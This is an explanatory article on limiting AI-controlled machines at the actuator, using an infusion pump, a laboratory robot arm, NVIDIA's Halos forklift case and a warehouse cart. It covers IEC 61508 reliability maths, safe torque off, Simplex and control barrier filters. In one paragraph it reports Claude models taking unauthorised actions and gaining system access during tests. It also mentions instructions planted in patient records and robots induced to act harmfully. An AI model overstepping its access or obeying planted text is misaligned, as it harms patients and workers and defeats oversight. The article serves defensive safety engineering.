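# Enforcing limits on AI at the actuator rather than in the model

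## What does it mean to put the limit at the actuator?

An actuator is a device that turns a command into a physical effect, such as a motor, valve, pump, heater or laser. AI systems now operate actuators in laboratories, factories and robots, and the builders of these systems have to decide where to limit what the AI can make the machine do. One option is to train or instruct the AI model to stay within bounds. Another is to put a separate check close to the machine that applies the same rule to every command, no matter why the model issued it.

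A gate is the last layer that checks commands before they reach the actuator. It can pass a command, change it or block it. The upstream system is everything that decides which command to send: the AI model, its instructions, its planner and the machine's ordinary controller. Intent is what the people responsible want an action to achieve. They rarely state it in full, so the upstream system has to infer it.

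Engineers were fitting machines with gates called interlocks long before AI. An interlock blocks an action until a stated condition holds. For example, it can keep a press from closing while its guard is open. Interlocks can be mechanical, electrical or programmed, and in factories they often run on a safety PLC, an industrial computer separate from the ordinary controller. The difference now is that a language model may be choosing the commands.

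A hospital infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, is a good example because its commands are simple and errors can kill. In this example, an AI agent, meaning a language model that can operate other software and equipment, sets the rate. This is still hypothetical for hospital pumps. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, knew of no AI algorithm in any smart pump, and most medical agents still only write reports or give advice, according to *VentAgent* (2026). But the components exist. *Beyond Human Error* describes how hospital record systems can already program pumps directly. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, used a conventional control algorithm to run blood-pressure drugs in two anaesthetised pigs. Sarkar (2026),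 in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, had language models dose insulin for simulated patients.

### One command, from the nurse to the motor

A patient is in shock, and a nurse asks the agent to keep the patient's mean arterial pressure at about 65 mmHg, the usual minimum target. The monitor reads 58. The pump holds norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels.

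The model takes in the request, the monitor reading and the patient's record, and outputs a decision to raise the dose to 8 micrograms a minute. A check could be placed inside the model at this stage, through training or a line in its instructions that gives a maximum dose. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, do not count this as an enforceable boundary, since the model may misinterpret or misapply what it reads. Based on running agents on instruments at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, they advise treating the agent as a "fallible operator". A person can also be a check at this stage, if the software holds the decision until the nurse approves it.

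A planner then breaks the decision into steps, such as raising the rate by 2 micrograms a minute, taking a new pressure reading, and repeating until the rate reaches 8. Ordinary code around the planner can reject a step that is too large or too soon after the last one.

Next, the ordinary controller turns the dose into a flow. If the bag holds 16 micrograms per millilitre, a dose of 8 micrograms a minute, or 480 an hour, requires a flow of 30 millilitres an hour. In some designs, the model only adjusts the settings of a conventional feedback controller, which calculates the rate from the gap between target and reading. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) rates that as the best trade-off between capability and guarantees, because designers can put explicit bounds on the model's influence. It finds no guarantees where the language model closes the control loop by itself.

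The figure of 30 millilitres an hour now crosses the hospital network. A gateway, a computer that all the agent's traffic to the pump must pass through, could block any kind of command that the agent should not send. Du and colleagues recommend a gateway for X-ray instruments because no change to the agent's code can remove a restriction enforced outside that code.

Inside the smart pump, the firmware, which is the software stored in a device to run its electronics, compares the requested rate with a drug library, the hospital's table of limits for each drug. At a soft limit, the pump shows a warning and the user can carry on. At a hard limit, the user has to enter a new rate or leave the library mode. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), who work for the pump maker Baxter, analysed 13.7 million infusions from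 90 institutions and found that users overrode, on average, 92.9 per cent of soft-limit alerts. Many of those overrides were probably sensible, since staff change doses all the time. But an agent with access to the same button could override a soft limit just as easily, so only the hard limit can block a rate. Users can still bypass the hard limit by running the pump in its basic mode, which doesn't use the drug library. About 4 per cent of the infusions ran in that mode.

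The firmware finally passes a speed to the motor drive, the circuit that supplies the motor's current. The drive can have its own limits on speed and current. After the drive, the only remaining limits are mechanical. For example, *Beyond Human Error* describes tubing connectors whose collars do not fit the standard fitting, so nobody can connect a drug to the wrong line.

A gate can't protect against anything that happens after it. A check on the hospital's server would therefore miss two kinds of attack described in *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots. In one, attackers place a device on the wire to a servomotor to alter commands in transit. In the other, they disable the drive's own limits.

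After a refusal, the machine still has to do something. Its safe state is the condition it is designed to enter when a check fails. For a press or a robot arm, that usually means power off. Stopping this pump is dangerous, because norepinephrine wears off quickly and the patient's blood pressure may fall as it does. Sriram and colleagues suggest a fixed infusion rate within set limits, with loud alarms. The US medical regulator, the FDA, asks pump makers in its 2014 guidance to analyse the hazards that a safety mechanism can itself create, for instance by acting too late or for too long.

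### Three questions a check can answer

An actuator can check whether a command is within physical limits. For the pump, this means comparing 30 millilitres an hour with a stored number, which firmware does well. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that staff had programmed doses as much as 29 times the hard maximum, and this comparison is enough to stop those. Choosing the limit is harder. Mamdani and colleagues explain that hospitals often set wide limits to reduce alarms and cover unusual patients, which leaves room for overtreatment within them. The check also depends on the pump's settings matching the bag. If someone has hung a bag of twice the expected strength, 30 millilitres an hour delivers 16 micrograms a minute, but the rate still looks normal.

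Another question is whether the command came from an authorised source. An intruder on the network could also send 30 millilitres an hour. Asking the first question would not catch this, because the rate is ordinary, but checking a key or digital signature can. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs a machine for coating mirrors with thin layers of material. The agent's key has a tier, and any call above that tier fails before it reaches the hardware. A key cannot establish whether the command makes sense, so an authorised agent that has misread the patient's chart can still send a mistaken command with a valid key.

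A command can specify an acceptable flow rate and come from an authorized sender, yet still fail to serve its intended purpose. Something close to this happened in the pig experiments. The controller infused norepinephrine to raise the first animal's blood pressure, as designed, but the animal was in the middle of surgery and had probably lost a lot of blood. Sriram and colleagues write that a transfusion would have been the best treatment. Neither a flow rate limit nor a signature check would have caught this problem. A check that could catch it would need the diagnosis and some reason to trust it, so it would have to duplicate much of the upstream system's work.

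### Why put the check outside the model?

Training influences a model's behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models took actions Anthropic had not authorised, gaining access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside test environment had left the internet accessible, so the incidents don't show how often a deployed model would do this. People have also got robots controlled by language models to act harmfully.

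A model can also go wrong because its inputs are wrong. It may treat text that someone has planted in a patient's record as an instruction from the nurse. Inputs can also be wrong without an attacker, because a sensor is faulty. Sriram and colleagues cite a finding that a common distortion of the arterial line signal affected 30.7 per cent of heart and vascular surgery patients and inflated the systolic reading by an average of 28.5 mmHg. An agent relying on that reading would cut the drug when the patient needed it. A gate would not correct the error, since lower rates are usually permitted, but a minimum rate and a limit on sudden changes would bound the damage.

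A fixed rule with three or four inputs can also be tested more thoroughly than a language model, which accepts any text and can be tried on only a tiny fraction of what it might read. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how researchers tested a neonatal unit's dose limits in 226 cases, on two imaginary babies of 1 and 3.5 kilograms, with rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high and with the rates of different drugs swapped.

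Sarkar's insulin controller shows how small such a rule can be. The model has no direct access to the pump. The dose that the patient receives is

u = S(â, s; ψ)

where â is the dose the model proposes, s is the recent record of glucose and insulin, ψ is the set of limits for that patient, and S is a fixed program. If the proposed dose would take the insulin active in the body above a cap, S cuts it to the cap. If glucose is already near the low end, below about 100 mg/dL, and falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute, S sets any extra dose to zero. A tester can try each rule on both sides of its threshold. The rules did not make the controller safe, however. In simulation, with this layer in the design, the better of the two models still had a failure rate of 1.60 per cent for adults and 1.48 per cent for adolescents, where failure meant glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL.

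One argument against relying on a gate is that it has little information to work with. Mamdani and colleagues note that many pumps have no link to laboratory results or medical history. A gate can also block a command wrongly. When the neonatal researchers reviewed 20 hard stops by hand, they attributed 5 to staff running the pump fast to fill the tubing.

### In the device, or in software just before it?

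Many systems with hardware in their name or description enforce their limits in ordinary software. The "chip" in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) is a program that tracks a robot's state, removes unsafe actions and returns an error message so that the language model can try again. Sarkar writes of "hardware-level constraints", but the study ran entirely in a simulator. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded AI Agent Systems at the Edge* (2026) uses "hard-coded" for a non-AI layer that vets every action. The term means that the rule is fixed but doesn't specify where it runs.

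The Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic opened to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026, for example, puts a check just before the device. It is a driver, software that translates between a computer and a piece of equipment. It gives an AI agent a file listing what the device can do and which safety limits will apply. Users supply the information for that file. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a driver cannot infer accurate limits on its own or guarantee that the list is complete.

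Where the limit sits matters most when something upstream fails or a command bypasses the upstream checks. In *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a system for running robots with AI agents, the software rejects malformed numbers and movements beyond the robot's joint, workspace and speed limits. The robot separately keeps its own joint limits, collision detection and emergency stop, which stay active when the software or the connection fails. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar bottom layer of analog or embedded circuits that clamp the actuator's output regardless of what the software above them does.

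A limit on the server that relays the agent's commands to the pump does not apply to commands that reach the pump another way. A limit in the pump's firmware covers every route into the device, although a firmware update can change it. A circuit that caps the motor's current is even harder to change remotely, but it applies the same cap to norepinephrine and saline, so the cap has to allow the fastest rate that any drug needs.

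Removing physical safeguards has led to deaths, as with the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine whose maker relied on software where earlier models had hardware interlocks. Du and colleagues want limits in firmware or in the instrument's control system wherever possible, and in fixed tool code otherwise. Fixed tool code will be common, since a laboratory or hospital often cannot change the firmware of a machine it has bought.

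## How does a safety controller refuse a command, and how reliable is it?

A safety PLC usually stops a command without receiving it. It has its own sensors on the machine and its own switch in the actuator's power circuit. When the sensors detect a dangerous condition, the safety PLC opens the switch. The ordinary controller can keep sending commands, but the actuator has no power to carry them out.

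Suppose an AI agent runs a robot arm that moves samples inside a fenced laboratory cell. For safety, the arm may have power only while the cell door is closed. A technician opens the door while the arm is moving, and the agent, which has no camera on the door, keeps sending the arm towards the next shelf.

### Inside a safety PLC

The door has a switch with two contacts, and each contact has its own wires to the safety PLC. On an ordinary PLC, a damaged cable that shorted the wires together would look like a closed door. The safety PLC sends brief test pulses through each contact and checks that they return on the right wire, so it detects the short circuit as a fault before anyone opens the door. Motion Control Tips, a trade website, lists this constant checking of inputs as one of the important differences between safety PLCs and ordinary ones.

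Two processors read the contacts, and each separately determines whether the arm may have power. Some manufacturers use two different types of processor, so that one design flaw is less likely to affect both. The processors then compare results, and if these differ, the safety PLC cuts the power without establishing which is right. In Rockwell Automation's *Logix SIS Architecture*, two complete controllers run the safety program side by side and check each other's results. Either one can respond to a demand, an event in which a safety function has to act to prevent harm. If one controller stops working, the other continues alone.

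The safety PLC also tests itself while it runs, because comparing results doesn't catch a fault that has no effect yet. For example, an output stuck on causes no trouble until the door opens. The PLC checks its memory and switches each output off, too briefly for the arm to react, to confirm that the output can still switch off.

A watchdog timer guards against the program hanging. It counts down independently, and the program has to restart it in every cycle. If the program hangs, the timer reaches zero and the outputs go off.

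The safety PLC has to keep a voltage on its outputs for the arm to have power, so a cut wire, a blown fuse or a dead safety PLC stops the arm just as an open door does. Each processor controls its own switch, and the two switches are in series, so either processor can break the circuit.

This design deliberately errs towards stopping, so it sometimes makes a false refusal, blocking a command that was safe or needed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by an industry group for functional safety, lists failure rates for a shut-off valve and its actuator of 3.9 per million hours in the safe direction and 2.1 per million hours in the dangerous direction without anyone noticing. With two such valves on a pipe, either of which can close it, a needless shutdown would happen about once every 15 years if every safe failure closed a valve. That is tolerable in a chemical plant,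 but would be less so for the norepinephrine pump, where stopping is itself a hazard. Engineers can reduce false refusals by fitting three sensors and acting when two agree, as the Association does for pressure sensors in its example.

The safety PLC doesn't have to be a separate box. Control Design's *From redundancy to reliability* notes that many models can also run the machine's ordinary automation. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends separating the two but permits combining them under certain rules, according to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), a lecture on protecting large machines. The rules must ensure that a failure in a less critical function can't disable a more critical one. Rockwell Automation allows only a dedicated safety task to carry safety functions, and its *Logix SIS Safety Concept* makes the customer responsible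 for the passwords. Password security is a serious concern with an AI agent on the network, because an agent that could log in as an engineer could rewrite the door rule, much as intruders tampered with a plant's safety controllers in 2017.

### Safe torque off

Safety PLCs used to stop motors through contactors, heavy switches that disconnect the motor drive from the mains. Most modern drives instead offer an input called safe torque off (STO). SEW-Eurodrive's *STO safety concept* describes the usual arrangement, in which an external safety controller removes a 24-volt signal from the input and the drive stops supplying power to the motor but stays connected to the mains.

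A drive turns a motor by rapidly switching power transistors on and off in a pattern that sends current through the motor's windings in the right order. The drive's processor calculates the pattern and signals the transistors through opto-couplers, which transmit the signals as light to keep the processor electrically insulated from the high voltages. The opto-couplers need their own power supply.

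STO cuts off that supply. In the drives that KEB America describes, one STO input controls the supply to the opto-couplers for the upper transistors, and another controls the supply to those for the lower ones. Current has to enter the motor through an upper transistor and leave through a lower one, so losing either supply removes the torque. Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)* describes the same logic, in which the motor can run only with voltage on both inputs.

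The ordinary controller can't override this because everything it can influence is upstream of the opto-couplers. It can change the target speed, and the drive's processor will calculate a new pattern, but the pattern no longer reaches the transistors. The agent running the laboratory arm could keep repeating its command, or exploit a fault in the drive's software, without moving the arm. In KEB's drives, the motor also can't restart until the STO channels have been reset.

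STO blocks every command, though, including the good ones, and it can't reduce an excessive speed to an acceptable one. It also doesn't brake the motor. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes STO's purpose as preventing an unintended start, with the motor coasting to a stop if it was already turning. If gravity is pulling on the load, the load may keep moving, so an arm holding something heavy also needs a mechanical brake.

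### What IEC 61508 measures

IEC 61508 sets requirements for safety functions. In the laboratory, the safety function removes power from the arm when the door opens, and it includes the door switch, the safety PLC and the STO circuit in the drive. A poor door switch makes the whole function poor, even if the safety PLC is highly rated.

In the 61508 Association's example, three pressure sensors, a safety PLC and two shut-off valves protect a pipe from overpressure. The probability that the whole chain fails when needed is 1.40×10⁻³, or about one failure in 717 demands. The valves account for 1.05×10⁻³ of this and the sensors for most of the rest. The safety PLC contributes only 2.24×10⁻⁶, less than 0.2 per cent of the total, so a PLC that never failed would improve the result by almost nothing. These figures assume that the yearly test finds every hidden fault. More realistic tests miss 15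 per cent of the valves' dangerous faults, because nobody checks for internal leaks, and 10 per cent of the sensors'. With those tests, the function fails once in 295 demands.

The standard divides failures into random and systematic. A random failure is a hardware fault that appears at an unpredictable time, as when a component wears out. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or program, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If someone has entered the arm's speed limit in the wrong units, two identical channels will both apply the wrong limit, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Manufacturers therefore have to control such mistakes through the way they develop and check the product.

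Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the standard's mathematics, argues that statistics is still useful for judging software, although some engineers conclude the opposite from this classification. A program that fails on a certain input will always fail on it, but how often that input turns up may well be random. A safety program's good record over ten years with human operators comes from the situations those operators produced. An AI agent may put the machine in different situations, and the record is weak evidence of how the program will perform in them.

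The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures at four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. If the safety function has to act no more than once a year, which is called low demand, the target is the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg). For functions that act more often, it is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) | High demand: dangerous failures per hour (PFH) |
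|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics* explains that the two columns describe the same requirement at exactly one demand a year, if a year counts as 10,000 hours. However, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) warns that PFD and PFH don't convert directly into each other for an existing system.

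SIL 3 allows up to 100 dangerous failures per billion hours, and that limit covers the sensor, the safety PLC and the STO circuit together. Each component should therefore use only part of it. Aerotech gives fewer than 3 dangerous failures per billion hours for its STO circuit.

### One channel and two

For example, one channel might have a rate λ of 5×10⁻⁷ undetected dangerous failures per hour, the figure the 61508 Association uses for a pressure sensor. That is an average of one such failure every 228 years. Technicians test the channel fully once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours.

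Just after a test, the channel is known to work and the probability that it has failed is zero. The probability then climbs steadily to λT, about 4.4×10⁻³, just before the next test, and drops back to zero. The average over the year is half the peak, a formula also given in *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020):

PFDavg = λT/2 = (5×10⁻⁷ × 8,760)/2 ≈ 2.2×10⁻³

The channel would miss about one demand in 457, which is in the SIL 2 range. Monthly testing would cut the probability of a miss to about 1.8×10⁻⁴, because hidden faults would be found sooner.

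Now add an identical channel, with either of them able to stop the machine. If their failures were entirely independent, both would have to fail in the same year, and the average probability of finding both failed would be (λT)²/3, or about 6.4×10⁻⁶. That would be better than SIL 4 requires, and it isn't believable. Two channels in the same cabinet share the heat, the power supply and the technician who maintains them. The standard's formulas allow for this with a factor β, the fraction of failures that hit both channels at once. With β at 5 per cent, and leaving out repair times and the failures that self-tests catch, the formula becomes:

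PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 ≈ 0.06×10⁻⁴ + 1.10×10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.15×10⁻⁴

With two channels, the probability of failure is in the SIL 3 range, about 19 times lower than with one. Common-cause failures account for 95 per cent of it, so a third identical channel would help very little. Making the two channels less alike would be a better use of effort.

All of these figures cover only random failures. Neither λ nor β reflects a wrong limit in the program, so a function can have an excellent PFDavg while enforcing a useless rule.

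### What changes when an AI sends the commands

A safety function's record depends on how often something upstream needs stopping. For low demand, the number of hazardous events a year is the demand rate multiplied by PFDavg, a relation that Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* uses to work backwards from the tolerable risk to the required SIL. If the ordinary controller does something dangerous once in ten years, the single channel lets through

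0.1 × 2.2×10⁻³ ≈ 2.2×10⁻⁴ hazards a year,

or one in about 4,600 years.

If an AI agent replaces the old controller and runs into the limit many times a day, the accident rate approaches the rate at which the channel itself fails, 5×10⁻⁷ an hour or about 4.4×10⁻³ a year. The channel stops every bad command until it fails, and then the next bad command gets through almost at once. Multiplying the number of demands by the probability of failure on demand no longer works. It would give 2.2 accidents a year for a thousand demands, though the channel fails only once in 228 years. The hardware is the same and is still in the SIL 2 range by the high-demand column, but accidents are 20 times as frequent as with the old controller.

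The second channel helps here too, but the agent's constant demand cancels the benefit. The two channels together let through about 2.4×10⁻⁴ hazards a year, slightly more than the single channel did with the old controller. This figure assumes that the first accident reveals the fault. If nobody notices because the harm is slow or out of sight, the agent's next bad command also gets through.

The low-demand figures therefore assume that the upstream system rarely fails dangerously. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* states that for a protection system to see no more than one demand a year, the machine and its controls must fail dangerously no more than once a year. Engineers can defend such a figure for a conventional controller from experience with similar ones. For an AI agent, they would need a record of how often it requests something dangerous on that machine, and the record would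 no longer apply if the model or its instructions changed. Without such a record, the cautious choice is to assume high demand from the start.

Another remedy is to catch most bad commands earlier. Ordinary code around the planner can reject a move towards an open door before it reaches the controller, which leaves few demands for the safety PLC. Designers can count this code as a separate layer only if it is independent of the PLC. In lecture slides on safety systems, Rausand requires proof that no common cause can disable both layers. A software check that reads the same door sensor as the safety PLC would fail that condition.

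Rausand also requires a protective layer to be specific, meaning that it guards against one particular hazardous event, so no SIL figure covers a harmful command that stays within limits. Suppose the agent misreads a label and the arm pours the wrong chemical into a flask, with the door closed and the speed normal. The safety function was not built to prevent this, so the event places no demand on it. The probability of failure on demand therefore doesn't cover the event, and a SIL 4 function would be no more likely to stop it than a SIL 1 function.

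### The AI and the safety controller in one robot

A mobile robot has little room for a cabinet of safety equipment, and robot makers want to put the AI and the safety controller in one computer. NVIDIA presented its system for this, Halos for Robotics, at the Automate trade show in June 2026. *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway* (Liang, 2026) describes it as an attempt to bring the safety design of self-driving cars to robots.

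The IGX Thor computer runs its AI models on the main processors and graphics hardware of a chip called Thor. The same chip contains a redundant set of processors with its own memory, which NVIDIA calls the Functional Safety Island. According to an NVIDIA product brief, the island also has its own power line and clocks to make it as independent of the rest of the chip as possible. Without separate power, a voltage dip that crashed the AI could also crash its monitor. Because the island and the AI still share a piece of silicon, a further safety microcontroller sits outside the chip, on the circuit board. It monitors faults and can trigger a safety response. Regular signals called heartbeats show that the parts are still running.

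NVIDIA rates the chip's protection against random hardware failures as "compatible up to" SIL 2, and the island's as up to SIL 3. These ratings cover components, so a robot maker who uses them still has to get the finished system certified by an outside agency, although NVIDIA's accredited inspection lab can examine the integration first.

The most detailed example in NVIDIA's launch article is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's onboard safety sensors often mistake the trailer's walls and cargo for obstacles, and it slows to a crawl or stops. NVIDIA's solution is to mute the onboard safety system while the forklift is inside, provided that nobody is near. Cameras in the warehouse watch the area, and AI software detects people and vehicles in the pictures. A small program, the Safety Decision Maker, then decides. NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* prints its core rule, which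 sends the mute command only if all of these conditions hold:

- The forklift is in the trailer.
- The count of people in the trailer is zero.
- Nobody is in the restricted area by the trailer's entrance.

In every other case, the program sends the command to switch the onboard safety system back on. If it detects a fault, such as missing heartbeats or outdated information, it keeps repeating that command, even after the fault clears, until it receives a release request. It denies release requests while any fault is active.

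This rule is sensible and easy to test, but it relies on facts supplied by AI, whose errors can switch protection off. In the laboratory cell, the worst the agent could do to the safety function was trigger it often. In the warehouse, the program adds one to its count when the cameras report a person crossing a line into the trailer and subtracts one when a person leaves. If the cameras miss somebody going into an empty trailer, the count stays at zero. The island would then apply the rule correctly to the wrong count, and its SIL 3 hardware would not correct it.

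NVIDIA has added a monitor that looks for blocked cameras and for images unlike those the AI was trained on, such as when the lights have gone out. When it reports a problem, the onboard safety system comes back on. A second monitor, which checks the health of the AI software, is only a preview. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, when this monitor reports a fault, the decision program logs incoming events without acting on them and doesn't command a safe state. If a forklift's onboard safety system was muted at that moment, it could stay muted when a worker walked in. NVIDIA states that this behaviour isn't validated for safety use. The whole package is an early-access release, and some of its features are not meant for production.

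Not every installation uses the island. Customers can run the decision program on the main processor, next to the AI software, where the hardware separation doesn't protect it. Even when the program runs on the island, NVIDIA's *Safety Core Guide* shows software on the main processor receiving the camera events and passing them to the island. A bridge program, also on the main processor and with full administrator rights, relays the decisions to the machine. The decision packets carry a checksum that reveals accidental damage, but any program can calculate it. An attacker with administrator rights on the main processor could in principle alter what the island receives or replace what it sends. NVIDIA offers a separate interface on which robot makers can run established safety protocols between the computer and the actuators.

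The heartbeats come every two seconds, and a companion application tolerates ten missed heartbeats by default, or about 20 seconds. That application slows a humanoid robot when a person is within two metres and stops it within one. At such distances 20 seconds is a long time, although the separate check for outdated information may act first. Restarting the decision program erases its memory of a fault, and NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* tells operators not to restart it to recover. The same document restricts the trailer application to one forklift, because with two in the area the system may not be able to tell which one a command is for.

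In the last step, which is conventional, an external PLC receives the decision program's commands and acts on the machine, according to NVIDIA's *Glossary*. The customer also has to supply the rule, because NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* leaves the decision logic to whoever installs the system. A certificate for the island's hardware can't show whether that rule is right for a particular warehouse.

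## How does the gate decide which commands to let through?

The simplest rule compares a command with a fixed number. More capable rules also use measurements of the machine and its surroundings, and can guarantee more if those measurements are right. A driverless warehouse cart shows the differences. An AI model sets the cart's speed, the top speed is 1.5 m/s, and the cart brakes at 3 m/s² after a 0.1-second delay.

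### Caps, rate limits and interlocks

A cap blocks or trims any command above a set value. It runs without a sensor or a model of the machine, although whoever chose the value needed some idea of what the machine can safely do. It guarantees only that the command doesn't exceed the set value.

Suppose the cart is moving at its cap of 1.5 m/s when a box falls in front of it. The cart travels 0.15 m before the brakes act and another v²/2a = 1.5²/(2 × 3) = 0.375 m while braking, for a total of 0.525 m. If the box lands 0.3 m ahead, the cart hits it at about 1.2 m/s, even though it never exceeded the cap. A cap of 1.07 m/s would prevent that collision. For a box 0.1 m ahead, the cap would have to be 0.53 m/s, which would slow the cart even when the warehouse is empty.

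A rate limit can restrict how much a value may change from one command to the next, or how many commands the actuator accepts in a given time. *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (Hasan, 2019) describes a checker for small Linux controllers that counts commands. A conventional control program sends a predictable number of commands in each cycle, so the checker drops any extra ones, which prevents an attacker from flooding a motor with commands. An AI agent's output is less regular, so its limit would have to be based on what the actuator can tolerate.

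The designer also has to choose what happens when the checker refuses a command. Hasan's checker can ignore the command, so that the actuator keeps following the last one it accepted, or it can send a predetermined safe command. Hasan suggests ignoring refused commands for an infusion pump, which would keep the norepinephrine from the earlier example flowing at its previous rate. Ignoring a refused command could be disastrous for the cart, because the last accepted command may have been to drive forward at full speed.

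An interlock adds a measurement to the rule. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, defines several such functions. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) lists them as including a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s and a monitored standstill, in which the robot stays powered while the safety system checks that it doesn't move.

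The cart's interlock could block forward motion whenever a distance sensor detects something within 0.6 m. To set this threshold, the designer needs to know only the cart's longest stopping distance, and the cart will then stop short of stationary objects. But the interlock would also block the cart from approaching a shelf at 0.1 m/s to unload, which is a false refusal. To avoid this, the rule must use both distance and speed.

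### Simplex: a backup controller that can take over

In the Simplex architecture, a decision module lets an untrusted, complex controller run the machine only while a simple, trusted safety controller could still take over and rescue it. *S3A* (2012) describes this as "using simplicity to control complexity". In an AI system, the model would be the untrusted controller.

The decision module works with what *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls recoverable states. If the safety controller takes over in a recoverable state, the machine will stay within its safety limits from then on. The cart's safety controller can simply apply the brakes, so a state is recoverable if

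0.1v + v²/6 < distance to the obstacle.

At 0.1 m/s the cart needs about 1.2 cm to stop, so it can creep up to its shelf. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, it needs 0.525 m. The module has to switch a little before that point, because the cart keeps moving until the next check. With a check every 0.05 seconds, the cart can travel another 7.5 cm at top speed, so the module has to switch at 0.6 m.

Simplex needs measurements of distance and speed, and a model of how the machine behaves under the safety controller, but it doesn't need a model of the AI. The operator can therefore replace the AI without proving the gate safe again, which *S3A* mentions as a strength of the design. But the guarantee depends on the safety controller and the decision module both running correctly. Early versions ran these two parts and the AI as ordinary software, and later versions moved the two trusted parts to a separate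 chip.

Braking is an easy backup to verify, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. For such machines, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, checked the backup controller's plans during operation instead of proving the controller safe in advance. Before a command goes through, the program works out what the backup would do next and checks whether that plan is safe. If it is, the machine carries out the command and the program stores the plan. If not, the machine follows the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues proved that this design is safe. In one case study, it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands.

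When Simplex switches, it discards the AI's command completely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this with filters that intervene gradually.

### Control barrier functions

A runtime filter uses the machine's current state to decide which commands keep it within safe bounds. Many recent filters for robots use a control barrier function, which lets the machine approach a limit, but more slowly the closer it gets. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues developed this approach with cars in mind.

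For the cart, let x be the distance to the obstacle and d the smallest distance allowed. The barrier function is

h = x − d,

and the cart is safe as long as h is not negative. When the cart approaches at speed v, h falls at that same speed, so dh/dt = −v. The filter requires that h fall no faster than αh, where α is a positive number chosen by the designer:

dh/dt ≥ −αh, and therefore v ≤ α(x − d).

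With x = 0.5 m, d = 0.2 m and α = 2 per second, the highest permitted speed is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s. If the AI requests 1.0 m/s, the filter cuts it to 0.6 m/s. A request for 0.4 m/s passes unchanged, and so does any request to back away. At 0.3 m from the obstacle, the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at 0.2 m it is zero.

If the AI keeps commanding speeds above the limit, the cart moves at exactly the limit and h shrinks as h(0)e^(−αt). Starting from 0.3 m, h is about 4 cm after one second and 0.5 cm after two, and it never reaches zero. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays in it, a property control engineers call forward invariance.

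A larger α makes the filter act later. To stay within the speed limit as it falls, the cart has to slow at a rate of αv. At 1.5 m/s with α = 2, that is 3 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver. With α = 3, the cart would need to slow at 4.5 m/s². The filter would start to slow it 0.5 m before the margin, but the cart needs 0.525 m to stop, so it would end up at least 2.5 cm inside the margin.

Most machines have several motors and more complicated motion. Let x now be the machine's whole state, such as the positions and speeds of all its joints, and u the command. The state changes at a rate f(x) + B(x)u, where f describes what the machine does by itself and B describes the effect of the command. As *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) writes it, the filter chooses

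u* = arg min ‖u − u_nom‖² over all u in U,

subject to ∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

u_nom is the command the upstream system requested, and U is the set of commands the actuators can carry out. The left side of the constraint is the rate at which h changes. The filter picks the command closest to the requested one among those that don't bring the machine towards the limit too fast. For the cart, f is zero and the filter outputs the lower of the requested speed and αh. This kind of problem is called a quadratic program, and a computer can solve a small one in about a millisecond.

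The filter has to measure everything that appears in h. It also needs a model of how the machine responds to any command, whereas Simplex needs only a model of the machine under its backup controller. But the filter can leave most of the AI's command intact. According to Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025), written by the head of the company that supplied the filter, one such filter kept pilots of the X-62A, a US Air Force test aircraft, within limits on altitude, area and G-force in 2024.

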